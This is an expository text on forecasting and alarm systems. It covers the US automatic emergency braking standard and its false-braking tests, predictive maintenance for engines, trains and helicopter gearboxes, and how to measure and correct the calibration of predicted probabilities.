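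A collision warning needs a longer forecast than automatic braking does. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.4 g needs the warning 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. The system brakes at 0.9 g, so it can wait until 1.3 seconds before impact. It can therefore warn early on weak evidence and brake only when a collision is nearly certain.

The US requirements are in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Both stages must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. NHTSA set a lower top speed for pedestrians partly because it is hard to tell a pedestrian who is about to be hit from one who will stay on the pavement.

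On a test track, the car must warn the driver and then avoid touching the target. In some tests the driver also brakes one second after the warning, hard enough to decelerate the car at 0.4 g.

| Target | Car's speed, no driver braking | Car's speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car 12–40 m ahead, braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
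| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | – |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | – |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | – |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | – |

The crossing test requires a real forecast. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.9 g has to start braking about 0.94 seconds before it would hit the mannequin. A mannequin walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's path is then still 1.3 m from the middle, so it has not yet stepped in front of a car that is 1.9 m wide. The mannequin always keeps walking, but a real pedestrian might stop there, and the car would have braked unnecessarily.

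### What the false-braking tests can show

The standard also includes two tests, both at 80 km/h, in which the car should not brake. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover trenches. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, and lies with its long side along the car's path. Steel reflects radar strongly, and some earlier sensors misclassified such plates as obstacles. In the other, called the pass-through test, the car drives between two cars parked 4.5 m apart.

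The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA answered that small decelerations are hard to distinguish from the effects of wind and engine drag, and are unlikely to cause a crash. The limit applies only to braking, so a car can give a false warning in both tests and still pass.

These tests can catch a system with either of two known faults. NHTSA describes them as a baseline that does not cover all the situations where false braking can occur. One industry group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test. Both tests take place in daylight on a straight, dry track at 80 km/h, whereas Honda, Porsche and Volkswagen worried about false braking at higher speeds. The equivalent United Nations regulation includes a curved road and a turning vehicle. NHTSA agreed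 that these are relevant to real driving but did not add them.

Even a perfect record on the track is weak evidence of how often a car brakes falsely on the road. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely no more than once per 100,000 km, testers would have to drive it about 300,000 km on ordinary roads without a single false braking. A test run covers about 111 m, so covering that distance on the track would take about 2.7 million runs, and every run would pass the same plate or the same two parked cars.

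At the assumed rate of one false braking per 100,000 km, a typical driver might experience one every five years. Rear-end crashes are rarer. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million involving light vehicles in 2019, and Americans drive roughly 5 trillion km a year, so there is about one such crash every 2.3 million km. There would be more than 20 false brakings for each of those crashes, which is the base-rate problem again. An unneeded emergency stop can also cause a rear-end crash.

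### Field data and the 2026 proposal

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimates that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Estimates like these compare crash rates with and without the technology, so they don't require judging whether a particular braking event prevented a crash.

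False braking is harder to count. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever AEB cut the speed by more than 20 km/h, but left this out of the 2024 rule. Volkswagen had pointed out that judging whether a braking event was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA said it would continue to monitor public complaints. These can reveal a serious defect, but they can't show how often false braking happens, because many drivers never report it.

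On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for meeting the standard from September 2029 to September 2031. It argued in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that the technology has improved less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency was also still seeking data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking two and a half years after issuing the rule.

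NHTSA had been more optimistic in 2024. It had tested six cars from the 2023 model year, and one of them avoided contact at least once in every required test with a vehicle ahead. But in the hardest of those tests it succeeded in only two of five runs, so the results showed that a car could meet the requirement, but not that it could do so reliably.

The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

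The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a car can have AEB that falls far short of the federal standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers, under which a system qualified if it slowed the car by 16 km/h in either of two tests, run at 19 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both. Many current systems do much better, but the federal standard requires a car travelling at 80 km/h to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle without the driver's help.

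Chase has a stronger argument about the harm of waiting. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The announcement of the proposed delay gives no comparable estimate of how much harm from false braking two more years of development would prevent. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, and a court challenge to the standard is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

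### Warning people before they make a mistake

Researchers cannot replay a near-miss on the road with and without an alarm, but they can come closer in a laboratory by giving the same people both kinds of alarm. In *TRAFA*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) did this with toy building blocks. They showed 20 participants a list of seven colours for one second and asked them to stack the matching blocks in that order.

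An overhead camera tracked the participants' hands, and a small neural network used the last second of movement and the positions of the blocks to predict hand movement over the next second. The predictive alarm went off if the network predicted that the hand would reach the stack and the last block the hand had touched was the wrong one. The reactive alarm went off only after the wrong block was in place. Each participant did two trials in each of seven conditions, in random order. One condition had no alarm, and the other six used either the predictive or the reactive alarm, given by sound, on a screen or both.

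| Average per trial | No alarm | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no wrong placement | 12.5% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Edits needed to correct the sequence | 2.70 | 2.06 | 0.74 |
| Alarms | – | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Correct blocks per minute | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Duration in seconds | 33.1 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The predictive alarm led to far fewer mistakes, with about the same number of alarms. The first row overstates its advantage, because a trial counted as a failure after one wrong placement, even if the participant corrected it. A reactive alarm only sounds after a wrong placement, so the trial had already failed by then. Correct blocks per minute is a fairer comparison, and it was 13% higher with the predictive alarm. Trials were no shorter with the predictive alarm, and some participants became more cautious and paused when it warned them.

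Both versions of the alarm also told the participant which colour should come next. Few people can memorise seven colours in a second, and a participant who had forgotten the order could move any block towards the stack and learn the next colour before making a mistake. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the hint, and an alarm that said only "stop" might have helped less.

Mokhtar and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, on recordings of people doing the task. Extending the hand's recent motion in a straight line, much as TTC does for cars, identified 54.1% of the coming placements, with a precision of 71.7%. Assuming that people would place whatever block they touched identified 78.7%, with a precision of 96.0%. The neural network identified 86.9%, with a precision of 99.1%.

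Those percentages fit a test set of 122 placements, in which the network made 107 predictions and got one wrong. With so few cases, the true share of wrong predictions could be as high as 5%. The network's task was also easier than a collision alarm's, because every trial contained about seven placements to predict and mistakes were common. Without an alarm, participants made at least one mistake in seven out of eight trials.

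## Forecasting machine failure

Models can forecast machine failures much further ahead than collisions, because a bearing or a compressor usually wears out over weeks or months, while a pedestrian can change direction in half a second. The response can therefore be a planned repair instead of an emergency stop. Engineers call this predictive maintenance. The older alternatives are to wait until a part breaks or to replace it at fixed intervals whatever its condition.

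### From sensor readings to a work order

A model can use past readings, such as temperature, pressure and vibration, to estimate the probability that a machine will fail within a set period, such as the next 30 days. To train this kind of model, engineers label each past reading according to whether a failure followed within 30 days. A model can instead estimate remaining useful life, which is the time or number of cycles before a component fails. For an aircraft engine, a cycle is usually one flight.

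Ramasso and Saxena, in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, describe three ways to estimate remaining useful life:

- A model, usually a neural network, learns to convert recent readings directly into a number of cycles.
- A model condenses the readings into a single health index, fits a curve to its decline and extends the curve to the level at which machines fail.
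- A program compares the machine's history with stored histories of machines that failed, and combines the remaining lives of the closest matches.

An estimate of remaining life can be turned into a failure probability if the model also predicts how far off it may be. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network that outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve. The probability of failure within h cycles is then

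P = Φ((h − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the network predicts 40 cycles with a standard deviation of 8, the chance of failure within 30 cycles is about 11%. With a standard deviation of 16 it is 27%, although the best estimate is still 40 cycles.

A rule then turns the forecast into a work order, which tells a technician what to inspect or replace and by when. Sharma suggests immediate maintenance if an engine has fewer than 20 predicted cycles left and the uncertainty is low, maintenance at the next planned stop if it has 20 to 50, and normal operation if it has more than 50. An engine gets an extra inspection if the standard deviation exceeds 15% of the predicted life. This last rule would apply to almost every engine close to failure, because the network's typical error on such engines was about 5 cycles, which is more than 15%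 of any prediction below 34.

### NASA's simulated engines

Sharma tested the network on C-MAPSS, a collection of simulated turbofan engine histories that NASA published for research on failure prediction. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues explain in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* that each engine starts with a random amount of wear, and then its airflow and efficiency decline exponentially. The simulator adds noise and records one snapshot of the sensors per flight. NASA considers one snapshot enough because the simulated wear is gradual, so an engine is unlikely to deteriorate suddenly during a flight.

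The training engines run until they fail. The test engines' recordings stop before failure, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain. The four main datasets differ in difficulty. The last two columns give Sharma's best root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Dataset | Operating conditions | Fault types | Test engines | Error, all engines (cycles) | Error, 30 cycles or fewer left |
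|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 259 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 248 | 20.0 | 7.2 |

Other methods have lower overall errors, down to about 11 cycles on FD001. Sharma's network does better near failure partly because its training weighted errors 2.5 times as heavily for engines with fewer than 30 cycles left. Without this weighting, the near-failure error on FD001 rose to 7.9 cycles. The range is also narrow, so always guessing 15 cycles would give an error of 8.7 if the true lives were spread evenly between 0 and 30.

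Root-mean-square error treats early and late predictions alike, but they have different consequences. *Predictive Maintenance*, an August 2026 paper on combat aircraft engines, notes that overestimating an engine's life can lead to a failure in flight, while underestimating it wastes money on an early replacement. NASA's score therefore penalises late predictions more. For each engine, let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true one. The penalty is

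e^(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative (the prediction is early)

e^(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or positive (the prediction is late)

The score is the sum of the penalties for all engines, and lower is better. A prediction 10 cycles late adds 1.7 points, and one 10 cycles early adds 1.2. At 50 cycles, the penalties are 147 points for a late prediction and 46 for an early one. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024), a few extreme errors can dominate the total. Sharma's worst late prediction on FD001 was off by 50.3 cycles and would add about 152 points, about the same as 88 engines with predictions 10 cycles late.

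The score is a crude proxy for safety. The penalty for predicting failure 10 cycles too late is only about one and a half times the penalty for predicting it 10 cycles too early, which hardly reflects the difference between a failure in flight and an early overhaul. The penalty also does not depend on how much life is left. It is the same for predicting 120 cycles when 100 remain as for predicting 30 when 10 remain, but only the second error is likely to leave a failing engine in service.

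### The same model in a test set and in a fleet

To turn the estimates into alarms, Sharma flagged every FD001 engine with a predicted life of 30 cycles or fewer. The network caught 24 of the 25 engines near failure and raised 3 false alarms among the other 75, so its miss rate and false alarm rate were both 4%. Of its 27 alarms, 24 were correct, a precision of 89%.

But the counts are small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 11%. Sharma also compared several thresholds on these same 100 engines before calling 30 the best, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

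Some of the study's other figures are harder to reconcile. On FD001, the network's standard deviation averaged 8.4 cycles, about half its typical error of 16.2. Sharma reports that the 95% intervals contained the true remaining life about 95% of the time, but intervals that narrow would normally miss it far more often.

Sharma recommends a threshold of 20 cycles for operators who put safety first, because the network missed no engines at that setting. But the threshold also defines which engines count as near failure. At 20, an engine with 25 cycles left counts as healthy, so leaving it in service is no longer a miss. The measured miss rate improves, but the operator has ten fewer cycles in which to act.

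A quarter of the test engines were near failure, which is far more than an airline would tolerate. Suppose that only 1 engine in 1,000 is within 30 cycles of failure, and that both error rates stay at 4%. By Bayes' rule, introduced earlier,

precision = (0.001 × 0.96) / (0.001 × 0.96 + 0.999 × 0.04) ≈ 2.3%

Among 10,000 engines, the system would flag about 10 that were near failure and 400 healthy ones. For half of its alarms to be right, it could raise at most one false alarm per 1,040 healthy engines. FD001 has only 75 healthy engines, and engineers would need to test about 3,100 without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the system met this limit.

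The false-alarm rate might be lower in a real fleet. An engine with 35 cycles left is easy to mistake for one with 30, and a well-maintained fleet would have few engines that close to failure. But real engines also produce misleading readings that the simulation leaves out.

### Why few real machines run to failure

Researchers can run simulated engines until they fail, producing hundreds of complete histories. Airlines and railways, by contrast, try to replace parts before they fail. Ramasso and Saxena note that real data often show faults growing but rarely follow them to failure. Many machines also lack suitable sensors, and companies may be unwilling to share what they record. When operators replace a part early, they don't learn how long it would have lasted. A later section discusses the problem this creates for retraining.

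Maintenance changes the readings too. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned GE Aviation and the operator Bristow Helicopters to study helicopter gearboxes. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes vibration measures that jumped after maintenance and healthy gearboxes whose normal levels differed. Faulty sensors had also contaminated the historical records. A network trained on smooth simulated wear gets no examples of healthy engines whose readings jump because a technician replaced a cable.

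The GE engineers had too few recorded faults to train a model to recognise each type. Instead, they modelled normal vibration and treated departures from it as possible faults, much as the video models described earlier learn from uneventful footage. Such a model can flag types of fault that were not in its training data, but it does not predict when the machine will fail.

### What the maintenance team receives

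Two 2025 studies by engineers at Alstom, a maker of trains and signalling equipment, show what information a railway alarm might give a technician. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) examines the motors that move a section of rail to send a train onto another track. A motor draws extra power when it starts and when the rail reaches its new position, and steady power in between. An obstacle or added friction changes that pattern.

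The network learned the patterns from one machine on a test bench. Ci and colleagues then ran it on 58,407 movements of 28 machines in a working metro, recorded over 121 days. It flagged 178 movements, about 1.5 a day. For each alarm, the technician would see the power curve, the likely type of fault and a confidence level. If the alarm showed "Obstacle, 95%", the technician might check the rail for debris. If the confidence was split between friction and power supply, the technician might check both.

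Experts confirmed all 178 alarms as genuine anomalies, and the paper reports a precision above 99.99%. That claim needs far more evidence, because 178 correct alarms in a row are also compatible with a precision of about 98%. The uncertainty is greater if a few faulty machines produced most of the alarms. The claim of a false-alarm rate below 0.01% of movements is better supported, because there were tens of thousands of movements and no known false alarms.

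The experts confirmed that the movements were abnormal, but they did not confirm that the machines would have failed. Ci and colleagues define an anomaly as unusual behaviour still within operating limits, and some anomalies may never become failures. The network's precision in forecasting failures is therefore unknown. Its recall in the field is also unknown, because nobody labelled the 58,229 movements that it did not flag.

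In *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) studied track circuits, which locate trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails. When a circuit fails, it shows the track as occupied, so trains stop. The researchers simulated ten types of fault in a laboratory, and their neural network identified the type correctly 99.3% of the time.

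It outputs a set of likely faults that should contain the true one 99% of the time. The average set held 1.06 faults, so the technician would nearly always get a single diagnosis. An empty set means the signal matches no known fault.

In one example, the network identified the fault 0.83% of the way from its first sign to complete failure, while a conventional method identified it at 58.95%. If the fault took 100 days to develop, the network would identify it on the first day and the conventional method on day 59. However, the laboratory faults developed over minutes, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the same process might take months on a railway and proceed unevenly. They leave predicting the time to failure for future work, so a planner would know what is going wrong but not how soon to send someone.

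The 99.3% accuracy also covers only the ten faults, so it does not include a false-alarm rate for healthy circuits. Because the dataset contains one experiment per fault type, the network may have learned to recognise those particular recordings and might do worse on the same fault in another circuit.

### Helicopter gearboxes over the North Sea

The CAA study gives more detail on how alarms perform in service. Many helicopters carry vibration sensors because a gearbox failure in flight can be fatal. In 2002, the monitoring system on a Super Puma gave no alert even though a gear in the main gearbox had a large crack. A separate detector found metal in the oil, but only because a second crack had released a fragment, and cracks of this type normally produce no debris.

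GE's new system combined several vibration measures into one score that measured how unusual they were together. On the old recordings, the score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before technicians removed the cracked gearbox. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about the crack when they developed the system. Bristow then tried the system on its working Super Puma fleet in 2006 and again in 2008.

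| | Existing system | New system | New system, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 2006 (9,951 flying hours) | 1,381 | 1,484 | – |
| Alerts in 2008 (11,096 flying hours) | 1,749 | 1,509 | 587 |
| Alerts per 100 flying hours, 2008 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 5.3 |

The 2008 counts for the existing system include alerts that an optional filter would have hidden from the operator. The engineers later applied the stricter threshold to the 2008 data, raising the required probability from 0.90 to 0.98. This is the probability that the readings were abnormal, not that the machine would fail. The change cut alerts by more than 60% and would have kept 14 of the study's 15 example cases from 2007 and 2008. That result is not a recall of 93%, because the engineers had picked the cases to illustrate the system's performance, and some were false alarms or had no known cause.

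The study's account of the 2006 trial has its own 15 example cases, six of which were faults that the existing system had not detected. Five of the six were faults in the monitoring equipment, and the other was a possible gearbox fault found in a review of earlier data before the trial began. The new system missed damage to three tail-rotor bearings that the existing one had detected. The engineers later added a model for that kind of fault, and it correctly flagged the old recordings.

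Neither trial could establish how many alarms were right. When Bristow removed a suspect gearbox, it asked the manufacturer for a strip report, which describes the condition of the parts after dismantling, but it received none in either trial. The study instead counted an alarm as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. An alarm would therefore also count as correct if it led to the replacement of a healthy gearbox that vibrated unusually.

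Misses are easier to count when they cause accidents. US railways use trackside detectors to find overheating wheel bearings, and accidents from axle and bearing faults have fallen by 81% since 1980, according to the Trains article *To prevent derailments, railroads should equip freight cars with sensors*. It also reports that the detectors missed 124 severely defective bearings in the United States and Canada between 2010 and 2018, and that 117 of these caused derailments. These figures do not give recall because they leave out the bearings the detectors caught.

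Some of these misses happen because a bearing can fail between readings. A train at 50 mph takes half an hour to cover the average 25 miles between detectors, but an overheated bearing can fail in one to three minutes. Before the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, according to WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*, three detectors measured the failing bearing at 38°F, 103°F and then 253°F above the air temperature. The last two detectors were 19 miles apart.

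*Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024), by the US rail regulator FRA, identifies the bearing as the probable cause. It adds that the procedures and staffing of the desk that handled detector readings may have contributed.

In July 2025, the railways lowered the bearing temperature that requires them to remove a car from service. The threshold is now 170°F instead of 200°F, provided that the bearing is hotter than others. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine*, from the railways' trade association, says this allows earlier detection without excessive false positives. The second reading at East Palestine would still have been too low to meet the new threshold. A rule based on how fast a bearing heats up between detectors might have caught the problem, but it would produce a different set of false alarms.

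### What an unnecessary replacement costs

An unnecessary replacement uses a spare part and a technician's time, keeps the machine out of service and wastes the old part's remaining life. In April 2007, Bristow replaced a Super Puma's accessory gearbox after its readings spiked briefly, although they had returned to normal before the removal. The CAA study suggests that the gearbox might have lasted until a replacement already planned for June. On another helicopter, a short circuit in a sensor cable led to unnecessary work on the tail rotor.

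Cautious triggers lead to more servicing. Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration*, adapted NASA's engine data to imitate instruments that drift and need resetting. On the FD001 subset, a trigger based on the best estimate led to 743 services and let instruments drift out of limits 90 times. A trigger based on a pessimistic estimate reduced these violations to 26 but required 2,386 services. That is about 26 extra services for each violation avoided, which makes sense only if a violation costs far more than a service.

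Maintenance can also introduce faults. In one of the CAA cases, technicians replaced a vibrating oil-cooler fan but found no defect in it. The fan had apparently been rubbing against its casing, which an overtightened metal band may have distorted. In another case, a faulty replacement data unit set off alerts for several healthy gears. Vibration on a third helicopter rose around the time of an engine change and fell when technicians next removed the engine, but nobody found the cause.

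These cases don't show how often unnecessary replacements introduce serious faults, but the rate matters. In the fleet where 1 engine in 1,000 was near failure, there were about 42 false alarms for each correct one. If every alarm led to a replacement, and 1 in 42 unnecessary replacements introduced a serious fault, the programme would create about as many serious faults as it caught.

Monitoring a flagged part first is cheaper than replacing it immediately and reduces the risk of replacing it unnecessarily. In November 2006, the existing system repeatedly flagged an accessory gearbox on one of Bristow's helicopters. Bristow monitored the gearbox closely instead of replacing it, and the readings began to fall later that month.

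## Whether the predicted probabilities are right

Whether to replace a suspect gearbox or keep watching it depends on how likely it is to fail, so a maintenance team needs the probability behind an alarm to be right. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Let V be the predicted probability, and let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibration then means that

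P(Y = 1 | V = v) = v

for every value v that the model produces. Discrimination is the ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones, which AUC measures. A model can have either quality without the other.

Suppose three models forecast which of ten pumps will fail within 30 days, and two of the pumps do fail.

| Pumps | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fail | 90% | 20% | 50% |
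| 2 | Keep working | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | Keep working | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Model A ranks the pumps perfectly, and a threshold of 75% would catch both failures without a false alarm. But its probabilities are badly wrong, because none of the eight pumps it put at 60% failed. A manager who services every pump with a predicted chance of failure of at least 50% would service all ten. Model B is calibrated, since 20% of the pumps failed, but it is useless for choosing which ones to inspect. Model C is also calibrated, and it narrows the search to four pumps.

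According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), acting on calibrated forecasts over a series of decisions never does worse than acting on the base rate alone. This guarantee does not cover Model A. If an unnecessary service costs as much as a missed failure, the manager's 50% rule leads to eight errors with Model A and two with Model B, whose forecasts never trigger a service.

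### Measuring the error

The Brier score is the average of (V − Y)², so lower is better. For Model A, two forecasts are off by 0.1 and eight by 0.6, which gives (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.36)/10 = 0.29. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the share of events that followed it. Despite the name, a high value is bad.
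- Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the base rate. It is high when the model separates dangerous cases from safe ones.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8, and is the same for every model.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
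| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |

Model A has the worst Brier score but would be the easiest to fix. Changing its 90% to 100% and its 60% to 0% would reduce the score to zero. Model B gives every pump the same probability, so changing that value could not separate one pump from another.

A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model B has one point, at 20% predicted and 20% observed. Model A has one point just above the diagonal, at 90% predicted and 100% observed, and another far below it, at 60% predicted and 0% observed. Real models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so engineers first group the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.

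Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal. The average weights each bin by its share of the cases (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). For Model A, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect ECE of zero by ignoring its inputs and always giving the base rate, as Model B does. The Brier score doesn't reward this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability of each case. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates. If all of Model A's forecasts fell into one wide bin, its ECE would drop from 0.50 to 0.46, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

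Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps between predicted and observed rates add to it whether they are positive or negative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the measured value falls as the sample grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. In *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, Preciado (2026) simulated a forecaster with a true ECE of zero and measured an ECE of 0.0195 on 2,000 episodes.

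### Why rare events make the error look small

Suppose a model scores 100,000 short windows of video from a ward camera. It gives 99,900 of them a 0.01% chance of a fall, and falls follow ten of them, as predicted. It gives the other 100 an 80% chance, but falls follow only 20. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, which seems very low. But nurses respond only to those 100 windows, where the predicted probability is four times too high.

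*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests using maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, where a large error would be dangerous. In this example it is 0.6, which reveals the problem. But *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out because bins with few cases can distort it, and the bins that trigger alarms for rare events usually have few cases.

In the test of *EVEREST* (2026), a model that forecasts solar flares, only eight of 71,729 windows scored above 80% for a strong flare within 72 hours. Flares followed all eight, but the scores averaged about 81%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) in that range was 0.19. The paper attributes this to the small sample, which is reasonable because flares would follow all eight windows about 19% of the time if the true probability were 81%. The test therefore can't show whether the highest scores are right.

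The paper's alarm counts are more informative about the middle of the range. Lowering the threshold from 0.46 to 0.24 added 82 alarms, of which 12 (15%) were correct, although each of those windows had a score of at least 24%. Some of the windows may overlap in time, which would make this weaker evidence than 82 separate cases. Still, the forecasts seem too high in the range where the choice of threshold matters. This would not affect the overall ECE much, because 82 windows are a small share of the test set.

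The paper also gives an ECE of 0.42 for the windows that a flare followed, but this doesn't measure calibration, which requires grouping cases by their score rather than their outcome. Model C, for example, was perfectly calibrated even though it gave both failing pumps a probability of only 50%.

A buyer should therefore ask how many cases triggered an alarm and how often the predicted event occurred among them. It takes about 60 independent alarms to measure a frequency near 80% to within ten percentage points. A model with a low ECE can still raise many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), an acoustic hazard study discussed in the next section, reports an ECE of 0.034 and 58 to 262 false alarms an hour.

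### Correcting the probabilities

Engineers can often repair a badly calibrated model without retraining it, by passing its scores through a correction curve. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

Here s is the raw score. B moves all the probabilities up or down, and A spreads them out or draws them together. Engineers choose the values of A and B that make the outcomes in a held-out sample most likely. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) fitted two such parameters for each detector before comparing calibration on 47 datasets. No detector was always best, and the ranking depended on how many labelled anomalies were available for training.

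Isotonic regression corrects predicted probabilities with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups of held-out cases, in order of increasing score, have event rates of 5%, 20%, 10% and 60%. The third rate is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average, 15%. The corrected probabilities are 5%, 15%, 15% and 60%.

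Platt scaling can work with fairly few events because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't correct errors that don't fit its S-shape. Isotonic regression can fit any rising shape, but it needs plenty of cases at every level because it sets each step to the frequency observed there. On the ten pumps, it would change Model A's 90% to 100% and its 60% to 0%, but two pumps are too few to support a 100% forecast. Both methods need labelled cases that were not used to train the model. Five falls would be too few to correct a ward camera's high scores reliably, even alongside a million safe windows.

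The held-out cases must also resemble the future ones. The conformal thresholds covered in the next section have the same limitation. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that their guarantee requires calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the data carries no information.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that a model's probabilities can be almost perfectly calibrated on its original test set and badly wrong on other data. After isotonic regression, one of its models for predicting chronic kidney disease had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.000 on the original test set. On patients from another dataset, the best versions of its five models had ECEs of 0.68 to 0.76. The change between datasets was extreme, because the share of patients with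 the disease differed by 39 percentage points and the researchers had to fill in seven of the inputs with statistics from the original data. The paper does not treat the result as an estimate of performance in a clinic.

### After a change of hospital or season

A different base rate is enough to spoil calibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and moved to one where 20% do. If sepsis looks the same in both hospitals, the correction is to multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

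(0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25

A predicted probability of 30% then becomes 49%. If a fall detector is calibrated on clips, a quarter of which show falls, and then used on a ward where 1 in 10,000 clips shows a fall, the same correction lowers a predicted probability of 90% to 0.27%.

In practice, other things change along with the base rate. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, published in 2026, predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after a repair of the aorta. It measures calibration with an intercept and a slope on the log-odds scale, whose ideal values are 0 and 1. An intercept above 0 means that the predicted risks are too low overall, and a slope below 1 means that the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low.

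| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | 0.005 | 1.633 |
| Calibration slope | 1.007 | 0.859 |

An intercept of 1.633 means that the true odds were about five times the predicted odds. If the slope were 1, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of about 36%, with a confidence interval of 22% to 54%. The model still ranked patients very well, so a report that gave only the AUC would not have shown that its probabilities were too low. The paper suggests that different care and discharge policies may have contributed.

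A model can also predict risks that are too high when it is used in a new setting. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a new area. The model's AUC was nearly 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304, so its forecasts were far too extreme. Calibration does not always get worse in a new setting. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* took several septic shock models built on one collection of intensive-care records and tested them on another. One model kept a slope of 1.08, while another with a slightly lower AUC had a slope of 0.33.

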